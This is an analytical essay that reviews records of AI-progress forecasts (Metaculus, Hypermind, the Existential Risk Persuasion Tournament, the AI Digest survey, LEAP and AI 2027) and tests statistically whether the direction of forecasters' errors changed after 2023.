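By 2023, Metaculus had resolved 152 AI questions, of which 64 were yes/no and 88 were about numbers or dates. The yes/no questions were too few to show whether the community was well calibrated. On the other 88, the community prediction had a better average continuous ranked probability score (0.096) than a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the allowed range (0.172). When Metaculus resampled the questions to check whether luck could explain this, the community scored as badly as the even spread less than 0.1% of the time.

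This is good evidence that the forecasts contained information, but they could still have been overconfident. A Metaculus researcher acknowledged in the comments that the community had been overconfident on the numeric questions where it scored worst. The platform's more sophisticated forecast, the "Metaculus prediction", was even more overconfident on these questions because it pushes the community's probabilities towards the extremes. It scored 0.103 on them, slightly worse than the community, although it did better on the yes/no questions.

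Metaculus did not report bias or coverage by period. It said that too few questions had resolved since Dillon's review to determine whether his conclusions had changed. The two records also overlap, so the larger one is not an independent test.

### A tournament with opposite errors in different categories

The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023, using the Metaculus prediction at the time each question closed. Judging by the published horizons, all 69 closed between about September 2020 and April 2021, well before ChatGPT's release. The last came due in February 2023.

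Prieto reversed the scale where lower numbers meant faster progress, so that a high PIT value always meant faster progress than expected. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the pooled questions then did not reject uniform PIT values at the 5% level. In a recalculation from the rounded values, the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative shares was about 13 percentage points, and rejection would have required about 16.

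Results differed widely across the four categories of question. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance, and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but that result was not significant. The table counts where outcomes fell relative to the forecasts' central 50% intervals, using the data behind Prieto's analysis.

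| Category | Questions | Slower than the interval | Inside | Faster than the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| Research papers | 17 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Computing power | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| All | 69 | 23 | 31 | 15 |

All 15 outcomes where progress was faster than the forecast interval were benchmark results. The 50% intervals contained 45% of all outcomes but only 31% of benchmark results. This is a clear case of cancellation across categories rather than periods.

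Some of the categories are also weak measures of AI progress. Prieto notes that the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers consists mostly of machines for numerical simulation, and that paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines.

### The same tournament divided by target date

The tournament's questions fall into three natural groups by target date, so the same data can also show whether the errors changed over time.

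| Target dates | Slower than the interval | Inside | Faster than the interval | Average PIT value, benchmarks | Average PIT value, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to June 2021 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| July 2021 to January 2022 | 6 | 11 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| July 2022 to February 2023 | 11 | 9 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

Coverage was 46%, 50% and 39%, differences that chance easily explains. The direction of the errors changed more. Across all categories, the average PIT value fell from 0.55 to 0.42 and then to 0.33, which means that outcomes increasingly fell short of the forecasts. A homogeneity test on these averages gives a p-value of about 0.03 if the questions are independent. For benchmarks, forecasters underestimated progress mainly at the earliest target dates. By the last group, their errors roughly balanced. (The PIT values and quartiles in the data disagree slightly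 for a few questions, but not enough to change this pattern.)

I would treat that p-value as much too small, because many of the questions shared an outcome. The best score on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test, was 90.94% on all three target dates. That score was above the interval for June 2021, inside it for January 2022 and below it for February 2023. A spike in the price of graphics chips caused the two largest misses on computing power, and a fall in technology shares in 2022 affected at least two of the economic questions.

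The comparison also confounds target date with horizon. All the forecasts closed within about eight months of each other, so those with later target dates had longer horizons. Forecasters may have expected too little change over a few months and too much over two years, even if nothing about the period itself was unusual. Prieto's notes on some of the early benchmark misses support the first half of this explanation. Forecasters seem to have anchored on the current record when no new result had appeared for a while.

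Prieto found no relationship between horizon and accuracy as measured by the log score, which rewards high probability density at the actual outcome. This is consistent with the change in direction, because the log score does not show whether a forecast was too high or too low.

Top Metaculus users and AI safety experts forecast an earlier set of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020. Prieto found no evidence of bias in the 34 questions that had resolved (23 yes/no and 11 numeric), but considered them too few to divide by category. They are also too few to divide by period, so they offer little help in detecting miscalibration confined to particular periods.

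### Surveys of AI researchers

A 2023 article from the blog Planned Obsolescence compares two surveys in which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organization, asked AI researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The article describes the 2016 forecasts as reasonably well calibrated overall, although progress was slower than expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming.

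The second survey took place in mid-2022, and within months AI systems could do things that the experts had expected to take years, such as writing a high-school history essay. Planned Obsolescence concludes that the experts' forecasts were less accurate than in the first survey. The change may well be real, but the early-resolution bias described earlier makes such a finding more likely so soon after a survey. The article gives no coverage figures for either survey, so it cannot establish how much calibration changed.

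### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts, one year in

In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI performance on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The forecasts were made between August and the end of September 2021 by participants on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results, which were for forecasts made nine to ten months ahead.

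| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% | Missed, too low |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | Missed, too low |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Contained the result |
| CIFAR-10 (image recognition under deliberate attack) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Contained the result |

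Two of the four results were outside their 90% intervals. For calibrated and independent forecasts, the probability of at least two misses is about 5%. The size of the error on MATH is more striking than the number of misses, but it depended on a single paper. The model Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%, and its result came out on the day the question resolved. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of far too low.

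The Hypermind interface limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may also have made the intervals too narrow. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 40% chance that removing the limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but he did not think it would have done the same for MATH. Steinhardt also commissioned a forecast for 2026 from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, which used software without this limit. The 2022 result on MATH was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

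Steinhardt believed that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, but he had few recorded predictions to support this. He later said that his impression came largely from informal conversations.

### The second year of benchmark forecasts

The next results came in June 2023, when *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) evaluated new forecasts for MATH and MMLU, including Steinhardt's own, which he had registered in July 2022. Comparing the two years splits the record by target date while keeping the forecast horizon similar.

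| Forecaster | Issue date | Target date | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | August–September 2021 | June 2022 | 50.3%, far above the forecast | 67.5%, far above the forecast |
| Hypermind | By 14 August 2022 | June 2023 | 69.6%, within the forecast range | 86.4%, far above the forecast |
| Steinhardt | 17 July 2022 | June 2023 | 69.6%, at his 41st percentile | 86.4%, at his 66th percentile |

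The Metaculus community's forecasts from the same date in July were similar to Steinhardt's but predicted slightly faster progress. Steinhardt described both sets of forecasts as well calibrated. Two outcomes are too few to support that claim on their own, and he acknowledged the small sample, though he argued that his written reasoning had also held up fairly well. The two outcomes were also not independent, because the record score on each benchmark came from GPT-4 or a version of it.

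Hypermind's forecasters missed on both benchmarks in the first year and on one in the second. Two questions per year are too few for any test to show that the miss rate changed.

The table gives one target date per round, but the 2021 forecasters also predicted MATH performance for June 2023. Their central forecast was 21%, and the actual result was 69.6%, which also exceeded their median forecast of 52% for June 2025. An analyst who sorted only by target date would group the 2021 forecasts with the much better ones from 2022. Sorting by issue date shows that forecasts for the same day improved greatly after people had seen Minerva's result.

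*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a later review, obscures this difference. It describes the whole experiment from 2021 to 2023 as showing that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress, with results in the far right tail of their distributions. In Steinhardt's account, the first year's results were in the far right tail. For the second year, he judged that some forecasters were well calibrated and others still too low.

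### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a larger set of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022. They tried both to forecast accurately and to persuade one another, and they could revise their answers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the last day for revisions as 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

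By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, climate technology and weapons, among other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that the two groups gave to four AI outcomes:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
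| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress on the three benchmarks and the Olympiad was faster than both the superforecasters and the experts expected. If the benchmark percentages are the probabilities of a score at least as high as the one achieved, the superforecasters' central 80% intervals excluded the actual scores on MATH and MMLU, while the experts' intervals contained all three benchmark scores. The Olympiad result was a serious surprise to both groups.

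Fisher's method, which treats the four probabilities as independent p-values, gives a combined p-value of 0.008 for the superforecasters and 0.13 for the experts. The evidence that the experts were miscalibrated is weak even if the outcomes were independent, which they clearly were not. General improvements in language models helped on all four questions, and two of the questions were about competition mathematics. If the outcomes were correlated strongly enough, they would amount to little more than one event that the superforecasters had given about a 10% chance.

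The tournament's forecasts also changed substantially over a few months. Steinhardt reports that in the first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%. Many of them had evidently not accounted for Minerva, and they raised their forecasts in the later stage. Some experts may have done better at first simply because they heard about Minerva's result in time.

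In climate technology, by contrast, forecasters overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

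Superforecasters and experts had nearly identical overall scores on the resolved questions within the experts' fields, even though the experts had given a higher probability to each of the four AI outcomes. Neither group's individual members beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly.

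The tournament gives reasonable evidence that superforecasters in 2022 expected too little progress on AI benchmarks. It cannot show whether their calibration was better or worse than in other years, because all the forecasts were made in the same five months.

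## Forecasts of AI progress since 2023, and whether the errors changed

The main records of newer AI forecasts begin around the end of 2024, two years after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament closed. By then AI companies were earning billions of dollars a year, so organizers could ask about revenue and everyday use as well as benchmark scores. Hundreds of people made forecasts, but few of the questions have resolved.

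### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Epoch AI, a research organization, analysed a survey in which the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 participants came through X and the AI Digest's newsletter. They were an unusual group, as half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Participants gave a central forecast for each quantity, and fewer than 40% added the optional 80% interval.

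| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
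| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast. That is weak evidence of bias, since at least four of five results would fall on the same side by chance 37.5% of the time. For two of the four, the forecast was almost exactly right. The RE-Bench result came from one model on five of the seven tasks, so a slightly different evaluation could have put it below the forecast. Among the benchmarks, only the Cybench forecast had a large error. Many participants had thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking ability.

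The errors on the other two questions were larger and went in opposite directions. Public concern about technology rose much less than the forecasters expected, while revenue was almost double the forecast. Part of the revenue error came from the question's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used a number for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4 from the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still far too low.

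The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category. If the probabilities were right and the events independent, the probability of all three happening would be 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65, or about 0.12. But the events may not have been independent, because one company decided all three ratings and a single capable model could raise several of them. With the strongest possible dependence, the probability would be 0.30.

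Coverage over the whole survey looks good, with 702 of the 906 intervals (77.5%) containing the outcome. (The OSWorld figure may be slightly out of date, because Epoch AI raised that outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication.) Coverage was 81% on the benchmarks and 65% on the other two questions, revenue and public concern. That difference would be about five standard errors if the intervals were independent, but they concerned only seven outcomes, and everyone who gave an interval for revenue faced the same surprise. If we treat each question as one observation, two of the 21 possible pairs of questions have average coverage at least as low as revenue and public concern, which gives a p-value of about 0.10.

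### FrontierMath before and after o3

The median of all the FrontierMath forecasts was 40%, close to the outcome of 40.7%, but earlier forecasts tended to be too low and later ones too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced results for o3, a model that spends longer reasoning before it answers, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, while the median after it was about 10% above.

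This is an unusually clear example of cancellation in AI forecasts because both groups answered the same question and an outside event separates them. The early group could not have known about o3. The later group may have overshot partly because the 24% came from OpenAI's own evaluation. The outcome was decided by Epoch AI's evaluations, in which o3's highest score was closer to 18.7%.

Still, this is one question, and different people answered it before and after the announcement. Something similar happened with the MATH benchmark in 2022, when forecasts for the same target date rose greatly after the Minerva result. In both cases, the forecasts were much too low before a sudden advance and much closer afterwards. If this pattern is general, it may be more useful to divide the record at the latest such advance than by calendar year.

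### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six questions with detailed resolution rules, and there are prizes for accuracy.

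For most numeric questions, panelists give the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their forecasts. For normal forecasts with small errors, these three numbers retain about 86% of the information that a full PIT value carries about bias, but only 37% of the information about width. An analyst will therefore need far more outcomes to tell whether the panel's intervals are too narrow than to tell whether the panel expects too little progress.

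The published range for a group runs from the median panelist's 25th percentile to the median panelist's 75th, so it leaves out disagreement between panelists, which accounts for about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts. For the share of US working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, this range is 9% to 28%. When Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' full distributions, the middle half of the combined distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. They warn readers not to treat the narrower range as an ordinary confidence interval.

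The table shows questions with results, including some whose target dates have not yet passed. The 5.7% for working hours and the 94% for FrontierMath come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review by a panel member.

| Question | Forecast issued | Target date | Median expert forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
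| FrontierMath, best score | Mid-2025 | End of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, best score | Mid-2025 | End of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 2025 | End of 2025 | about 4% | 5.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | November–December 2025 | End of 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | End of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

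For FrontierMath at the end of 2025, the outcome of about 41% fell just inside the experts' range of 23.3% to 41.3% but above the public's range of 20% to 35%. Later scores are harder to compare with the forecasts because the benchmark was revised in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, some of which may have lowered earlier scores. Even so, the revision can hardly account for the whole rise from about 41% to 94%.

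The working-hours result may not mean that panelists underestimated growth, because the baseline they saw was later revised. That baseline was 2%, from an early version of a study of how people use AI at work. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%. The median forecast of about 4% was double the baseline that panelists saw, but it implies no growth from the revised one. If panelists had expected a doubling from 4.1%, they would have forecast about 8%, an overestimate of the 5.7% outcome.

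*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its own survey, says that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. Its main evidence is that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro soon after the survey closed, the score the median expert had expected at the end of 2030.

A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the advance was smaller than a jump from 7% to 33% suggests. Progress may still have continued quickly, since Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

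The bigger difficulty is that early results can reveal errors in only one direction, as with questions that resolve early. A new record score can show that a forecast was too low, but a forecast that was too high can't be identified until the deadline.

The latest forecasts in the table may soon prove too low as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within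 three weeks, the measured horizon had passed the public's forecast and come close to the other two, with more than seven months left in 2026.

### AI 2027, a scenario that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that, overall, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

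The estimate of actual progress as a share of the predicted pace depends on how the forecasters combined their predictions. Giving each category of prediction equal weight produced an estimate between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the forecasters consider this a worse measure. The METR time horizon grew at 104% of the pace that their model should have produced, but at only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

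The total also combines errors in opposite directions. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The revenue gap has since widened. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

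A later grading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), puts the pace of progress at roughly 70% to 90% of what the scenario predicted. This could mean that progress sped up or that the scenario's later predictions were better. But the forecasters also removed some old predictions from the evaluation, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of these, for SWE-bench Verified, was among the scenario's worst errors, so dropping it would raise the average pace even if progress had not sped up.

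*AI 2027* described what its authors thought most likely (the mode) rather than a median, so its errors are not directly comparable with those of a panel. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode comes before the median, so events should arrive later than the mode more than half of the time. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI coder was 2030, while the model behind the scenario gave December 2028. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace may therefore have been close to, or even faster than, what some of its authors expected.

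Averaging the forecasts of *AI 2027* and a panel like LEAP would produce a smaller bias than either has alone, so pooling forecasters makes sense when the aim is accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. But an analyst checking calibration should keep the groups separate, because their errors can cancel just as errors in different periods do.

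### Todd's review of his own forecasts

Todd wrote in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and he joined LEAP that August. In his October 2026 review, he concluded that almost everyone, including himself, had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Three of the outcomes fell inside his intervals. For the other two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, he had forecast much slower progress than occurred.

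The intervals are probably 50% intervals, since LEAP asks for the 25th and 75th percentiles. If so, a calibrated forecaster would average 2.5 hits in five, so Todd's three hits are unremarkable. They would also be unremarkable for 80% intervals, where a calibrated forecaster gets three or fewer hits 26% of the time. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for Todd's true coverage runs from 23% to 88%. If his forecasts had no bias, two misses would both be on the slow side one time in four.

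Some results are also provisional. Todd counts his forecasts of the METR time horizon and of AI revenue at the end of 2026 as hits, but both could still turn into misses. His central forecast for revenue was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high. The target date of his 32% forecast for FrontierMath is uncertain too. He gives it as the end of 2026, whereas Murphy and colleagues list the target dates as 2025, 2027 and 2030. The forecast was too low for either year.

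Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected two mistakes, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. He had set his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster trend since 2024, and he had underestimated how quickly a score can rise once it leaves the bottom of the scale. Both explanations are plausible, but his record of five forecasts cannot confirm the improvement. Even if both misses were among three earlier forecasts and both later forecasts were hits, which is the split most favourable to his claim, the p-value would be 0.30, because three of the ten ways to place two misses among five forecasts put both in the first three.

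Todd's tally leaves out a yes/no forecast in which he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet validated it, and doing so could take several years. If the proof holds, it would be stronger evidence against his earlier forecasts than either of the two misses.

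### All the records in one table

The next table compares these results with the earlier ones. "Faster" means the outcome was above the median forecast, on a scale where higher means more progress. Unlike the others, the counts for the Metaculus tournament leave out outcomes inside the central 50% interval. This makes its record look more one-sided, but an unbiased forecaster would still miss equally often on each side. The table includes only questions whose target dates have passed, except for the International Mathematical Olympiad question, which resolved when AI reached the gold-medal standard.

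| Forecasts issued | Record | Benchmarks: faster | Benchmarks: slower | Other measures: faster | Other measures: slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Metaculus tournament | 15 | 7 | 0 | 16 |
| 2021 | Hypermind | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| 2022 | Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2022 | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| | **Before 2023** | **23** | **9** | **0** | **16** |
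| 2024–2025 | AI Digest | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 | LEAP experts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | **Since 2023** | **4** | **1** | **2** | **1** |

The totals count FrontierMath once because the AI Digest and LEAP asked about the same outcome. The table omits *AI 2027*, because it has no median forecasts, and Todd's forecasts, which cover the same questions as those of the rest of the panel.

The benchmark errors show no sign of a change. Progress was faster than forecast in 72% of cases before 2023 and 80% since, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1. Over both periods, 27 of 37 outcomes were faster than forecast. If the outcomes were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 0.8% of the time. But if every pair had a correlation of 0.1, the 37 outcomes would carry about as much information as eight independent ones, and a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur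 by chance 29% of the time. The evidence therefore suggests a persistent tendency to underestimate benchmark progress but doesn't establish one.

The other measures seem to show a reversal. Before 2023, all 16 outcomes outside the interval were slower than expected, while two of the three since then were faster (Fisher's test, p = 0.018). The yes/no questions show a similar change. In Metaculus's questions up to 2021, the probabilities added up to 17.5 events and 11 happened, while in the AI Digest survey they added up to 1.55 and three happened. If the forecasts were calibrated and the outcomes independent, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 0.7% of the time. Both results would remain significant after Holm's correction for three comparisons.

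Neither holds under more realistic assumptions. The 16 slow outcomes before 2023 came from three categories: research papers, computing power and economic indicators. If the correlation between any two of these outcomes were 0.2, the 16 would count as about four independent outcomes, and the p-value would rise to 0.14. The result also depends on the revised baseline for working hours. If the working-hours outcome counted as slower instead of faster, the p-value would be 0.16 even with all 16 treated as independent.

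For the yes/no questions, the p-value would be about 0.09 if OpenAI's three ratings tended to rise together as strongly as their probabilities allow and the 41 older questions had a correlation of just 0.05.

### Did the forecasts change, or the questions and the people?

A real shift in the errors is plausible. Forecasters in 2020 and 2021 expected the economic effects of AI to grow faster than they did, but later forecasters may have underestimated them because chatbots became a commercial success so suddenly. The revenue error in the AI Digest survey was large even after correcting the baseline, and the respondents were already more optimistic about AI than most people. Todd adds that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Like all early results, this one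 is one-sided, but the forecast seems unlikely to prove too high unless revenue falls before the deadline.

However, the older questions outside benchmarks covered different things from the later ones. The number of papers on a topic and the speed of the world's supercomputers measure the resources that go into AI, whereas revenue and working hours measure how much people use it. A forecaster who overestimated the first kind and underestimated the second in every year would still produce a reversal in the table. Reweighting the categories can't correct for this, because none of the later questions that have resolved is about the number of papers or the speed of supercomputers.

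The forecasters changed as well, and FrontierMath shows how much this can matter. All these groups were forecasting the score at the end of 2025, which turned out to be 40.7%:

- The AI Digest participants gave a median of 40%, about a year ahead.
- The LEAP experts gave 31%, roughly half a year ahead, and the public gave 27%.
- The 22 people who answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* had a latest estimate of 42.4%.

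Forecasts usually improve as the target date approaches, but here the experts did worse than the AI Digest participants despite having half as long to go. The likely reason is that the groups were different people with different information, though an analyst who sorted the forecasts by issue date would conclude that forecasters became more pessimistic during 2025. The AI Digest showed later participants a current score of 24%, while LEAP showed its panelists 19%. The two groups expected gains of 16 and 12 points from these scores, so the different starting points account for about half of the gap between their forecasts.

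Attrition can change the makeup of a panel without any action by the organizers. The number of experts who completed the LEAP survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. If those who left were less interested in AI, or expected less from it, the forecasts in later waves would look more optimistic even if no one had changed their mind.

Selecting forecasts after their outcomes are known can produce whatever error the selector finds interesting. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a scorecard of the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Of the five that had settled, one came true and the other four had expected too much too soon. Someone who read only this scorecard would conclude that people overestimate AI, while someone who read only about forecasts that AI had outpaced would conclude the opposite, and both could be right about the predictions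 they had read.

On balance, the records do not show that the direction of errors changed between forecasts made before 2023 and those made since. The most consistent pattern is within periods, where forecasts of benchmark scores tend to be too low just before a sudden advance and more accurate soon after it. The evidence for this pattern comes from two advances, Minerva and o3, and people noticed it after the fact.

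### How many resolved questions would decide it

The table has only eight distinct outcomes since 2023, five benchmarks and three other measures. If 30% of outcomes were faster than the median in one period and 70% in the other, Fisher's test would need about 30 independent outcomes in each period to detect the change 80% of the time. For a change from 50% to 70%, it would need about 100 in each.

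Real questions come in groups that share a cause. In the earlier example of correlated batches, four related questions counted as 1.6 independent ones. At that rate, detecting the larger change would take about 75 questions in each period, and detecting the smaller one would take about 250. LEAP asks 60 to 70 questions a year, but many concern 2030 or 2040, so even 75 resolved questions will take several years to accumulate.

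If a single cause, such as the general pace of AI research, affected all the questions, adding more of them would not help much because the effective sample size would soon approach its limit. The analyst would then have to treat each year of forecasts as one observation and shuffle whole years. With three years before the change and three after, even a perfect separation between the two periods has a two-sided p-value of 0.10. With four years on each side it is 0.03, so a significant result would first become possible with forecasts issued from 2025 to 2028, provided that four comparable years exist from before 2023.

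The forecasts would also have to come from the same people answering the same kinds of question at the same horizon. LEAP has shown that this is feasible. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from its first wave about how important AI will be by 2040, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, the average forecast rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. Attrition cannot explain that change, but nobody will know until 2040 whether it was a correction or an overreaction. Repeating a question with a one-year horizon every year would give an answer much sooner.
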